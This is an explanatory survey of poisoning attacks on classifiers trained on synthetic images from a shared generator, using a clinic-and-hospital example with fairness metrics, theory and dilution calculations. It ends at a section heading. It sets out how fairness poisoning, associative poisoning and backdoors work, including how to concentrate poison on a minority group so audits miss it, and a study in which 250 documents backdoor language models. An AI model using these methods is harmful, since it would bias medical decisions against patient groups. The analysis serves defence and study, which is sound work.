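# Data poisoning with synthetic images: effects on accuracy and group fairness when training data are scarce

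## What poisoning, synthetic images and group fairness mean here

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. It poses a particular problem for organisations that have too few images of their own and add generated ones. Suppose a small clinic wants software that uses photographs of skin lesions to flag patients who should see a specialist, but has only a few hundred labelled photographs. A larger hospital has many thousands that it cannot release, but it has trained an image generator on them and lets the clinic generate as many new pictures as it likes. The clinic trains its software on those pictures and never sees the hospital's data. If the hospital's data were skewed, by accident or design, the clinic's software may inherit the skew even though the generated pictures look ordinary.

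Like the clinic, developers commonly have enough data to validate a model (hundreds of samples) but not enough to train one (thousands), according to Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*. Researchers are building the kind of generator the clinic relies on. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) presents a method for producing labelled chest scans that could in principle replace the original patient data, and tests it by training one set of models only on real scans and another only on synthetic ones.

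### Generators and training sets

The clinic's software is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. The hospital's software is a generative model, or generator, which learns from a collection of images to produce new ones that resemble them. Three types of generator recur in this literature. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them from those codes, so decoding a random code yields a new image. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, so it can start from pure noise and produce an image.

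These families differ in distribution coverage, meaning how faithfully the output reproduces the proportions in the training data. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models*, check coverage by comparing how common a sensitive feature is in the training data and in the output, allowing a difference of about 0.05. Their diffusion models generally stayed within that margin, but one of their GANs, trained on handwritten digits, produced zeros 80% of the time when they should have made up half the output. Good coverage makes a generator a usable substitute for data, but it also passes on any skew in the data more or less intact.

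A synthetic image here is an image produced by a generative model and used for training. Synthetic-only training uses nothing else, while mixed training combines synthetic and real images. Luo and colleagues call these zero-shot and few-shot learning, respectively, but both terms have other meanings elsewhere in machine learning. The real share, written ρ, is the fraction of the training set that is real, so synthetic-only training has ρ = 0. *Assessment of Using Synthetic Data in Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Jahagirdar, 2025) trained a network to outline tumours using a mix of real brain scans and images from a ready-made GAN. Judged by eye, the network traced tumour boundaries best with the ρ = 0.4 mixture. *CytoDiff* (2025), a study of white blood cells, compares a classifier trained on real images, on synthetic images and on both.

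Mixed training is a form of augmentation, which enlarges a training set without collecting new cases. Ordinary augmentation transforms existing images by flipping, cropping or blending them, while generative augmentation adds images from a generator. Kulynych and colleagues distinguish a generator trained on the developer's own data from one that draws on an outside source. The first kind can smooth the classifier's decisions somewhat but adds no new information about the patients it will be used on. An outside source can add such information, which is why a clinic with few images would want one, but it also lets a stranger's choices affect the training set.

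### What an attacker wants and how the poison gets in

Luo and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by aim into accuracy poisoning, fairness poisoning and backdoors. Accuracy poisoning makes a model perform worse overall. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls it availability poisoning, because it effectively prevents anyone from using the model. The simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies training examples with wrong labels. NIST notes that the attack may need a large percentage of such examples to work.

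Fairness poisoning widens the gap between demographic groups while keeping overall accuracy high. This definition is narrower than older usage because, according to Luo and colleagues, most earlier attacks on fairness also reduced accuracy. NIST's classification includes a similar attack, subpopulation poisoning, which targets the model's predictions for everyone who shares some set of features.

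A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model assign inputs containing a particular mark, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so overall accuracy and comparisons between groups may not reveal the backdoor. NIST traces the idea to 2017 work that used a small patch on some of the training images as the trigger.

Poison can reach the clinic's classifier by several routes, whatever the attacker's aim. The hospital itself may train its generator on a skewed selection of its records. Luo and colleagues study this attack, with the hospital as "sharer" and the clinic as "receiver". Every record in the selection can be genuine and correctly labelled, because the harm comes from the skewed proportions.

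An honest hospital may also pass on someone else's poison, for instance from an open or crowdsourced collection that an outsider altered. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack of this type that changes how often two features occur together while leaving each feature as common as before. If two unrelated features each appear in half of the images, each of the four combinations (both, neither, only the first, only the second) makes up 25%. An attacker could raise "both" and "neither" to 35% and lower the other two to 15%. Each feature would still appear in half of the images, so checking the features one at a time would reveal nothing, but the correlation between them would rise from 0 to 0.4. If one feature is a patient's sex and the other a diagnosis, a generator that reproduces the correlation passes it on to every classifier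 trained on its output.

An attacker can also skip the generator and put samples straight into the classifier's training set. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, study an attacker who adds samples to a clean dataset. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study one who replaces a randomly chosen fraction of the dataset with arbitrary data. The poisoned share, written α, is the fraction of a dataset that the attacker chose or altered. Adding 10% to a clean dataset gives an α of about 0.09, while replacing 10% of it gives an α of 0.10. The value of α also depends on which dataset it describes. When the poison is in the hospital's data, α is a fraction of the generator's training set, and the clinic's own training set may contain no image that the attacker chose or altered.

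Finally, generated images can do damage unintentionally. In *Self-supervised brain lesion generation for effective data augmentation of medical images*, training on artificial lesions improved a model built from a dataset of 655 images and worsened one built from a dataset of 33. The researchers suspect that visible edges around the artificial lesions did serious harm only in the smaller dataset. A clinic whose results get worse cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is an attack or a poor image generator.

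### Measuring accuracy and fairness

Write Y for the true label of a test image (1 if the patient needs a specialist, 0 if not), Ŷ for the classifier's prediction and S for the patient's group. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \max_{s,s'} \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s') \right|$$

It takes no account of who is actually ill. The equalized odds gap does. It compares groups on the true positive rate (the fraction of ill patients whom the classifier flags) and on the false positive rate (the fraction of healthy patients whom it flags), and keeps the larger difference. For two groups, labelled 0 and 1:

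$$\Delta_{EO} = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, S=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, S=0) \right|$$

Both gaps run from 0 to 1. Chan and Tong point out that both reach 1 when the prediction simply equals group membership, so that the classifier flags everyone in one group and no one in the other. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier serves least well:

$$A_{worst} = \min_{s} P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid S=s)$$

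Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds because they thought demographic parity flawed in two ways. A decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the percentages match. And it can fault a perfect classifier. If 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, a classifier that makes no mistakes has a demographic parity gap of 0.20 and an equalized odds gap of 0. More generally, when two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) but different rates of illness p₀ and p₁, the demographic parity gap equals

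$$|TPR - FPR| \times |p_1 - p_0|$$

which is zero only if the illness is equally common in both groups or the classifier flags the ill no more often than the healthy. This is the sense in which, as *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) notes, the two criteria are in general incompatible. In medicine, where diseases often are more common in some groups than in others, a demographic parity gap is therefore weak evidence of unfairness taken alone.

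An increase in the gap after poisoning is better evidence, because the illness rates in the test set have not changed. Luo and colleagues measure damage in this way. Let f be the classifier trained on unpoisoned data, f′ the same classifier trained on poisoned data, and acc(·) accuracy on a clean test set. Accuracy loss and fairness loss are then

$$\ell_{acc} = \frac{acc(f) - acc(f')}{acc(f)}, \qquad \ell_{fair} = \Delta_{DP}(f') - \Delta_{DP}(f)$$

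Accuracy loss and fairness loss are on different scales. Accuracy loss is relative, so a fall from 80% to 76% counts as 5%, whereas fairness loss is the plain difference between two gaps. In a synthetic-only experiment, the baseline model f is also trained on generated images, but from an unpoisoned generator. Neither measure includes any harm those images do on their own, because that harm is already in the baseline.

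### Equal accuracy, unequal treatment

Suppose the clinic tests its classifier on 200 photographs, 100 each from groups A and B, and half the patients in each group need a specialist. The table compares three classifiers, using invented figures to show how the measures behave.

| | Clean | Poisoned | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: ill patients flagged (of 50) | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Group A: healthy patients flagged (of 50) | 10 | 20 | 5 |
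| Group B: ill patients flagged (of 50) | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Group B: healthy patients flagged (of 50) | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

All three classifiers label 160 of the 200 photographs correctly. The clean classifier misses 10 ill patients in each group. The poisoned one misses none in group A and 20 in group B, but it flags no healthy members of group B, so its overall accuracy is the same. It flags 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Accuracy loss is therefore 0 and fairness loss is 0.40. Worst-group accuracy doesn't change either, because each group has 20 errors, all false alarms in group A and all missed patients in group B. For the uneven classifier, which works less well for group B, worst-group accuracy falls while the demographic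 parity gap stays at zero. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore miss a harm.

A classifier's accuracy limits how large its demographic parity gap can be. For two groups of equal size and equal illness rates, the gap can be at most 2 × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.10 at 95% accuracy. If the illness rates differ by d, the limit rises by d. In this test set, each mistake changes the number of flagged patients in one group by one, so 40 mistakes can create a gap of at most 40 patients in 100. The poisoned classifier has already reached that limit, the largest gap possible at 80% accuracy. The complete segregation that Chan and Tong describe would lower accuracy here to 50%, which any clinic would notice. A classifier trained on scarce data tends to make more mistakes, which raises the limit and lets an attacker create a larger gap.

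An attacker has good reason to make a model unfair while keeping it accurate. NIST observes that attacks on accuracy can usually be detected because they badly degrade standard performance measures. Luo and colleagues add that an organisation may never deploy an inaccurate model, in which case making it unfair achieves nothing, while an accurate but biased model may stay in use for a long time. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that, for some learning problems, an attacker can make any learning algorithm return a classifier that is optimal in accuracy but very unfair. They think this bias is especially likely to go unnoticed when, for privacy reasons, the system does not receive the sensitive attribute when it makes predictions.

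All this assumes that nobody is checking the groups, as Chan and Tong state. A clinic that records each test patient's group can compute the gap in minutes, but the estimate is imprecise if the test set is small. With 100 patients per group and about half of them flagged, chance gives the measured gap a standard error of roughly 0.07, so a true gap of 0.40 would stand out and one of 0.10 might not. Equalized odds is harder to estimate because it splits each group again into ill and healthy patients. For example, the 18 made-up records in *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, produce an equalized odds gap of 1.0, the largest possible. That figure comes from the false positive rates of two groups with three negative cases in total.

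## Theory of poisoning and dilution in small training sets

### How much poison a training set can absorb

The number of poisoned images that a training set can tolerate depends on its size and on how hard the task is to learn. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean samples to predict accurately, a training set of N samples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones, whatever defence the developer uses. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove samples.

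The formal conjecture applies to one test input x₀ at a time. Let y₀ be its most likely label, and let n be the size of the smallest training set with which some learner predicts y₀ with at least a fixed probability τ. The conjecture is that, for every learner, an attacker who alters on the order of N/n samples can reduce the chance of predicting y₀ to 1/k, where k is the number of classes, which is no better than a random guess. Harder inputs have a larger n, so the attacker needs to alter fewer samples. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a 1 is easy to recognise but a 6, an 8 and a 9 look more alike. Similarly, a common lesion might have a large n on a skin tone that few of the photographs show, even if the same lesion is easy to classify in other patients.

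The intuition comes from sampling. Suppose a learner needs n = 300 samples and the training set has N = 6,000 images. If N/n = 20 of the images are poisoned, a random draw of 300 contains one of them on average, so the learner cannot count on a clean draw. The same reasoning gives a limit of 2 in a set of 600 images. These limits are only orders of magnitude, because the conjecture leaves the constants unspecified. As a share of the training set, the limit is 1/n, or 0.33%, in both cases, but an attacker has to slip only two images into the smaller set instead of 20. If a developer has fewer than 300 real images, N is below n and the rule allows less than one poisoned image.

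Generated images increase the training set size N, but they increase the tolerance to poisoning only if they are as good as fresh clean samples. A generator trained on skewed records can bias all of its output, in which case the clinic adds poisoned images as it enlarges its training set.

Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against poisoning, attains a tolerance on the order of N/n. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so an image that the attacker inserts or removes affects only one model. With n = 300, a set of 6,000 images yields 20 models, and if all of them agree, the attacker must corrupt about 10 to change the outcome. A set of 600 yields two models, and corrupting one is enough for a tie. Wang and colleagues also strengthened this defence with augmentation, which lowers n.

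### What is proved and what is not

Wang and colleagues checked the rule in three artificial settings. In the easiest, the learner already knows which images belong together and must only find out which of k labels goes with which cluster. This takes on the order of k clean samples, and poisoning on the order of 1/k of the set defeats any learner. In the hardest, the labels of m different inputs have nothing to do with one another, so the learner can only memorise them. The corresponding figures are m and 1/m. (The proofs exclude learners that ignore the training data, such as one that always answers "cat".)

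In the third setting, the samples of k classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions around k centres. The bounds depend on a total variation distance v, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is close to 0 when the test input is almost as near to the second-closest centre as to the closest. Learning needs at least on the order of k/v samples, and poisoning a fraction on the order of v/k of the training set is enough to make any learner fail.

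A more general argument underlies these cases. Suppose that the true distribution is U, and that under another plausible distribution V the right answer for x₀ would be different. To answer correctly, a learner must in effect tell U from V. Wang and colleagues prove two facts about this problem:

$$n \ge \frac{\tau}{v}, \qquad \text{samples the attacker must alter} = vN \text{ on average}$$

The first holds because each clean sample adds at most v to the learner's ability to distinguish U from V. The second holds because an attacker who changes vN samples can make a dataset from U look exactly like one from V. If v is 1/300, the learner needs at least 300τ samples and the attacker needs to change N/300, which is the conjectured scaling.

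However, the argument has a gap because τ/v is only a minimum for n. When labels are noisy, the learner may need many more samples, and the rule then becomes too pessimistic. Suppose specialists would refer 51% of patients with a certain kind of lesion, and the classifier has to learn that referral is the more common decision. A majority vote over 2,500 labels gets this right about 84% of the time, so take n = 2,500. For a set of 100,000 such labels, the rule gives a limit of about 40 poisoned samples. But the expected majority is 51,000 to 49,000, so an attacker would have to flip about 1,000 labels to erase it, which is 25 times the limit. This ratio grows to 250 if the true rate is 50.1%, so no fixed constant corrects the rule for tasks of this type.

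The scaling does hold in the worst case. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who sees both the training set and the test example and then alters a share α of the training set. Their results depend on the VC dimension d, a measure of how rich a set of classifiers is (the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way). Hanneke and others had shown that when some classifier in the set makes no mistakes, the best achievable error is on the order of dα. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the best achievable excess error is about √(dα), up to logarithmic factors.

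Both results limit the number of poisoned samples to about N/n. In the mistake-free case, keeping the error below ε requires α to stay below about ε/d, which is εN/d samples. Clean learning takes on the order of d/ε samples, so the limit is about N/n. In the noisy case, α must stay below about ε²/d and clean learning takes about d/ε² samples, so the limit is again about N/n. These bounds are consistent with the lesion example because they describe the most difficult distribution for each learner, and the attacker only has to cause an excess error of ε, which is much less than complete failure on one task.

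The difference between the two cases matters a good deal for a small training set. Two poisoned images in 600 make α about 0.0033. With d = 10, and ignoring constants, the mistake-free bound is 3% and the noisy bound is 18%. The noisy bound also requires a randomised learner, because Hanneke and others had shown that an attacker can drive any deterministic learner to an error close to 1 with a small α. The randomised learner of Chornomaz and colleagues picks each classifier with a probability that falls exponentially as the classifier's training error rises, so a few samples cannot change the outcome very much.

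Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that the conjecture can greatly overstate the power of an attacker who only wants to make the model worse overall, especially one who can insert samples but not remove any. They add that n is usually unknown. They ran the best available attacks on linear classifiers, inserting poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Test error rose by less than 4 percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, by about 9 points on a set of dog and fish images, and by more than 30 points on a collection of emails. In a Gaussian model, they proved that a dataset resists this type of attack when its classes lie far apart, vary little and leave the attacker a small range of permissible samples. Bounded pixel values may help image data meet the last condition.

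### Fairness and the size of the smallest group

The theory of poisoned fairness has a similar structure, with the size of the rarest group playing the decisive role. Konstantinov and Lampert, whose attacker rewrites a random fraction α of the training set, put a number on how unfair an accurate classifier can become. Let P₀ be the share of the smaller group in the population. For every learner there is a task on which, with probability at least one half, accuracy is the best possible and yet the demographic parity gap exceeds the achievable one by at least

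$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0},\ 1\right\}$$

With α = 0.05, the guaranteed excess is 0.05 for two equal groups, 0.25 if the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, and 1, which means complete segregation, if it makes up 2.5%. These figures do not depend on the sample size, so collecting more data from the same contaminated source does not reduce them.

The attacker can also damage accuracy and fairness together. With α = 0.05 and P₀ = 0.1, another theorem guarantees an excess error of 5.3 percentage points and an excess fairness gap of 0.29. For equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups, the share of samples that are both positive and from the disadvantaged group replaces P₀. This share is smaller, so the guaranteed damage is usually greater.

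The proof for the joint attack on accuracy and fairness uses two possible worlds that differ in two rare types of image. In one world, type 1 images come from ill minority patients and type 2 images from healthy majority patients. In the other, the types are swapped. The attacker adds samples from the world that is not real until both versions are equally common in the data. The learner must then choose between two classifiers, each right in one world, with no basis in the data for choosing. Because the rare images are a small part of the population but a large part of the minority, the wrong choice reduces accuracy slightly and fairness greatly.

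These are existence results for tasks that Konstantinov and Lampert built to be hard, and their learner must return one classifier from a fixed set. A real lesion classifier may do much better than the bounds suggest. Konstantinov and Lampert also show that, given plenty of data, suitable learners come within a constant factor of the bounds.

*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) studies how much accuracy a learner loses when it must satisfy a fairness criterion on poisoned data. It reaches more favourable results by letting the classifier ignore the image and answer at random with some probability, which may differ between groups. If a fraction α of the data is poisoned, the loss for demographic parity is on the order of α, no worse than without a fairness requirement. For equal opportunity it is on the order of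 √α, and no method can do better. For equalized odds the attacker can force a constant loss however small α is. At α = 0.01, leaving constants aside, the first two losses are 1% and 10%.

The ranking follows from how easily an attacker can distort each rate. If a classifier correctly flags 95% of the ill patients in a small group, a few poisoned samples can raise the apparent figure to 100%. To bring it back to 95%, the learner would have to find exactly the right cases to misclassify, so it may lose less accuracy by raising the other group's rate to 100% and accepting more false alarms. Under equalized odds, the attacker can set both the true and false positive rates of a small group to almost any value, and the learner must then match them in the large group.

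The guarantee of Blum and colleagues covers accuracy on clean data but fairness only as measured on poisoned data. A classifier that satisfies it may therefore still treat the groups unequally in practice. How unequally depends on how far poison can shift a group's apparent rate of positive predictions. If the group makes up a fraction r of the clean data, they show that the shift is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha}$$

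This expression is the poisoned share within the group when all of the poison goes there. If a training set has 400 images, 40 of them of minority patients, and 20 poisoned images labelled as minority patients are added, the poison makes up 4.8% of the whole set (20 of 420) but one third of the minority group (20 of 60). If the classifier flags half of the 40 genuine minority patients and all 20 false ones, the minority's apparent flag rate rises from 50% to 67%. Added to the 360 majority images instead, the same 20 would make up 5.3% of that group. For these values of α and P₀, the worst-case excess gap of Konstantinov and Lampert is 0.24 for demographic parity and, if half of each group is ill, 0.44 for equal opportunity.

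An audit that measures only the poisoned share of the full dataset would miss this concentration. The concentration would also be hard to spot by eye, since 60 minority images in a set of 420 look no more suspicious than 40 in a set of 400.

### Diluting a label gap with real images

Adding real images to a skewed synthetic set should weaken the skew, and in the simplest case the effect is linear. Write r_s for the fraction of positive labels among the real images of group s, and q_s for the same fraction among the synthetic images. Let ρ_s be the real share within group s. The fraction of positive labels in the mixture is then

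$$\rho_s\, r_s + (1-\rho_s)\, q_s$$

Suppose that the real data are balanced, so r₀ = r₁, and that the two groups have the same relative sizes in the real and the synthetic data, so ρ₀ = ρ₁ = ρ. The real terms cancel when one group's fraction is subtracted from the other's. A label gap of δ = q₁ − q₀ in the synthetic part therefore becomes

$$(1-\rho)\,\delta$$

in the mixture. If δ = 0.4, an equal mix leaves a gap of 0.2. Reducing it to 0.05 requires ρ = 0.875, or seven real images for every synthetic one. A clinic with 400 real images could then add only 57 synthetic ones, which largely defeats the purpose of generating them.

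The formula fails when group proportions differ between the two sources. Suppose the 400 real images again include 40 from the minority, while the generator supplies 200 from each group. The overall real share is 0.5, but it is 0.64 in the majority and only 0.17 in the minority. If the synthetic labels are 70% positive in the majority and 30% in the minority, and the real labels are 50% positive in both, the gap in the mixture is 0.24, while the formula gives 0.20.

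Mixing real and synthetic data can create a gap between groups even when neither source has one. For example, a developer might ask a generator for equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, so that 50% of the synthetic labels are positive in both groups. If only 20% of the real labels are positive in both groups, and the group sizes are the same as before, the mixture is 31% positive for the majority and 45% for the minority. This gap of 0.14 arises without any attack. Developers can avoid it by generating images for each combination of group and label in the proportions that the final mixture should have.

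A second assumption is that the real data are balanced. If they have a gap γ, the mixture has a gap of ργ + (1−ρ)δ, and the real images' gap may add to the poison's or cancel it. Some gap is almost certain in small samples. With 50 real images per group and half of the labels positive, chance alone gives γ a standard deviation of 0.1.

The meaning of ρ also depends on how the developer trains. Many training procedures draw real and synthetic images at a chosen rate, whatever the size of each pool. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), which concerns object detection, uses ten synthetic images for each real one but draws half of each batch from the real pool, and describes this as standard practice. Counting files gives a ρ of 0.09, which would shrink a synthetic gap of 0.4 only to 0.36, while counting the images drawn during training gives a ρ of 0.5, which would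 shrink it to 0.2. The count of images drawn is the relevant one, although the model then trains on each real image many more times and may memorise it.

Finally, (1−ρ)δ is the gap in the training labels, and the trained classifier's demographic parity gap may be larger or smaller. If nothing in the images reveals the patient's group, the classifier cannot reproduce a gap that depends on it. If the group is visible, the classifier may exaggerate the gap. A classifier that maximises accuracy always gives the more likely label, so among otherwise ambiguous images a 55:45 split in the labels can become 100:0 in the predictions. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether fairness loss falls linearly as ρ rises, and the results of Luo and colleagues help to settle this.

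### How much weight real data should get

The dilution formula favours as much real data as possible, but a developer with few real images also has to consider accuracy. The classic treatment is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a learner that gives weight w to its error on target data (here the real images) and 1 − w to its error on data from another source (here the synthetic ones). Up to logarithmic factors, the error beyond that of the best classifier is at most

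$$C\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}\;\sqrt{\frac{w^2}{\rho}+\frac{(1-w)^2}{1-\rho}}\;+\;2(1-w)D$$

where N is the total number of images, d is the VC dimension and C is a constant. D measures the mismatch. It combines how differently the two sources look to the classifiers under consideration with the error of the best single classifier for both. The first term is the cost of limited data and is smallest at w = ρ, where every image counts equally. The second term is the cost of mismatch and disappears at w = 1, where the learner ignores the synthetic images.

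Giving some weight to synthetic data lowers the bound only if the uncertainty from having few real images, C√(d/N_real), is larger than 2D, where N_real is the number of real images and D measures the mismatch between synthetic and real data. Poison that changes the relationship between images and labels increases this mismatch.

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, are more optimistic. They analysed training on weighted mixtures of real and surrogate data, their term for anything that stands in for the target data, in several classical statistical models and tested it on datasets from different fields. Surrogate data can reduce test error significantly even when unrelated to the original data. They trace this to Stein's paradox, the finding that, when estimating several quantities at once, pulling all the estimates towards an arbitrary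 fixed point lowers the total error. The benefit depends on choosing the best weight. They found that a scaling law approximately describes the test error of a mixture and can predict both that weight and the amount of surrogate data to add.

*Beyond Real Data* (2025) also predicts an optimal ratio of synthetic to real data. Test error is U-shaped in the proportion of synthetic data, and the proportion that minimizes it depends on the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic data, which is roughly the effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The best weight may be hard to guess without measuring. In *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025), the best weight moves in one direction and then reverses as the number of model parameters per sample changes.

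Model collapse is the deterioration of models that train on the output of other models. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that the problem generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero. Reweighting the data fixes this only by removing nearly all of the synthetic data's influence. Larger models generally deteriorate more once the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) quantifies the effect in a simple case. As the dataset grows with ρ held fixed, the excess error approaches (1−ρ)² times M, a measure of the squared mismatch. This is the same dilution as before, squared because the error is a squared quantity. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, a quarter of M remains however much data is added from the same mixture.

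The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible, as a small calculation shows. Consider a linear regression with 20 parameters, a noise variance of 1 and a mismatch M of 0.04, where the developer has as many synthetic samples as real ones. An estimate from real data alone has an excess error of about 20/N_real. Combining separate estimates from the two sources with weights w and 1 − w gives

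$$w^2\,\frac{20}{N_{real}}+(1-w)^2\left(\frac{20}{N_{real}}+M\right)$$

| Real samples | Error, real only | Error, equal weights | Error, best weight | Best weight on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.0083 | 83% |
| 20,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0105 | 0.00098 | 98% |

With 400 real samples, even an untuned equal mix of real and synthetic data has a lower error than real data alone. With 20,000, the equal mix has ten times the error of real data alone because its error cannot fall below 0.01, and the best weighting discards almost all the synthetic data. Strong model collapse applies to the bottom rows of the table, whereas developers with scarce data are in the top rows. Poisoning makes their case more like the lower rows. If an attacker raises M to 0.16, equal weighting with 400 real samples gives an error of 0.065, which is worse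 than using no synthetic data, and the best weight on real data rises to 81%.

Some researchers dispute the broader claims about collapse. *Position* (2025) distinguishes a model that performs worse than one trained on real data from a chain of models whose error grows without limit. Unlimited error growth is unlikely if new synthetic data are added to the old real data instead of replacing them, even when real data become a vanishing fraction of the total. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a result of this type for maximum likelihood estimation, a standard way of fitting models, under standard assumptions and with enough samples in each round. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. This dispute is mostly about many generations of models, whereas the clinic trains once on the output of one generator, so the relevant quantity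 for the clinic is the mismatch M.

Tuning the weight w also improves fairness less than accuracy. Developers normally choose w based on accuracy on a validation set. Fairness poisoning is designed to leave accuracy high, so they may choose a large weight for the synthetic data, which keeps (1−ρ)δ large.

### Share or number of poisoned samples

In everything so far the harm depends on the poisoned share, but a well-known result on language models appears to contradict this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and training text in proportion to their size. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the text to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with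 250 documents, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

They found the same pattern when fine-tuning existing models, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the backdoor. Continued training on clean text did weaken an existing backdoor, though slowly and to varying degrees.

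The result does not refute the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which limits how much poison the best possible defence can tolerate. Ordinary training may fail at a much lower dose. The type of attack is probably a more important difference. Clean documents never contain the trigger phrase, so they provide no evidence against the hidden rule, and adding more of them does not dilute it. A label gap between groups can be diluted, because every correctly labelled real image of a minority patient counteracts the poison.

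Theory supports the view that the poisoned share of the training data determines how much an attack harms general performance. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that a learner that must achieve error ε on any distribution can tolerate only a malicious share below ε/(1+ε), or 4.8% for an error of 5%. Conversely, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that a learner can keep its error close to the corrupted share when the distribution of inputs is known. In both results, only the share matters once the sample is large enough.

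Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the same question in language models. They found that the loss of quality on clean text followed a power law α^a, where α is the poisoned share and the exponent a is not a whole number. They proved that in a smooth, well-behaved problem the exponent would be 2, so halving the share would quarter the damage. To explain the difference, they solved a regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In that model, the exponent depends on how much data the learner has relative to the number of parameters. For one choice of the tail (q = 4 in their notation), it is 1.5 with ample data and 0.67 when data and parameters grow in proportion. Ignoring constants, a poisoned share of 1% then causes damage of 0.001 in the first case and 0.046 in the second. If something similar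 holds for image classifiers, small doses of poison would be considerably more harmful when data are scarce.

The evidence for image backdoors is less direct, because Souly and colleagues tested only language models. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) worked out how strong a trigger must be for a given poisoned share α. In a model whose internal features stay fixed during training, the required strength is proportional to α^(−1/2), so cutting the share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger 10 times as strong. In a model that learns its features, as modern networks do, the exponent is −1/4, and the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. Experiments on three standard image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs) confirmed that feature learning lowers the trigger strength an attacker needs.

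On this account, a fixed number of poisoned images would slowly lose some of its effect as the clean set grows. With twenty times as much clean data, the trigger would need to be about 2.1 times as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues needed no change. But the calculation assumes unlimited data, so it does not include the number of poisoned samples and cannot show whether some minimum number is necessary.

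Data-scarce image training also differs from the language experiments in ways that favour the attacker. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for a single pass through the data, whereas image classifiers usually make many passes (Wang and colleagues used between 200 and 1,000), so the network trains on each poisoned image hundreds of times. The language result was surprising because 250 poisoned documents sufficed among billions of words. The clinic has no such mass of clean data, and in a set of 400 clean images, 250 poisoned ones would be 38% of the total.

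When poison reaches the clinic through a generator, the poisoned share of the source data matters again, even for backdoors. Suppose a generator reproduces the proportions of its training data. If 250 of the hospital's 25,000 records are poisoned, about 1% of the generator's output will carry the poison, and a clinic that generates 400 images will receive about four poisoned ones. If the same 250 records sit among a million, the clinic will receive on average one poisoned image in every ten sets of 400. For a fixed number of poisoned records, the clinic therefore receives fewer poisoned images as the source dataset grows, unless the generator copies poisoned images more often than their share would suggest.

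## Experiments with a poisoned generator shared with a data-poor user

Experiments are needed to determine how much of a skew in the hospital's records reaches the clinic's predictions. The most direct evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who simulated both sides of the exchange. They poisoned the sharer's data, trained generators on it and measured the accuracy and fairness of the receiver's classifier. They then varied the proportion of real images that the receiver mixed in.

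### What the sharer controls

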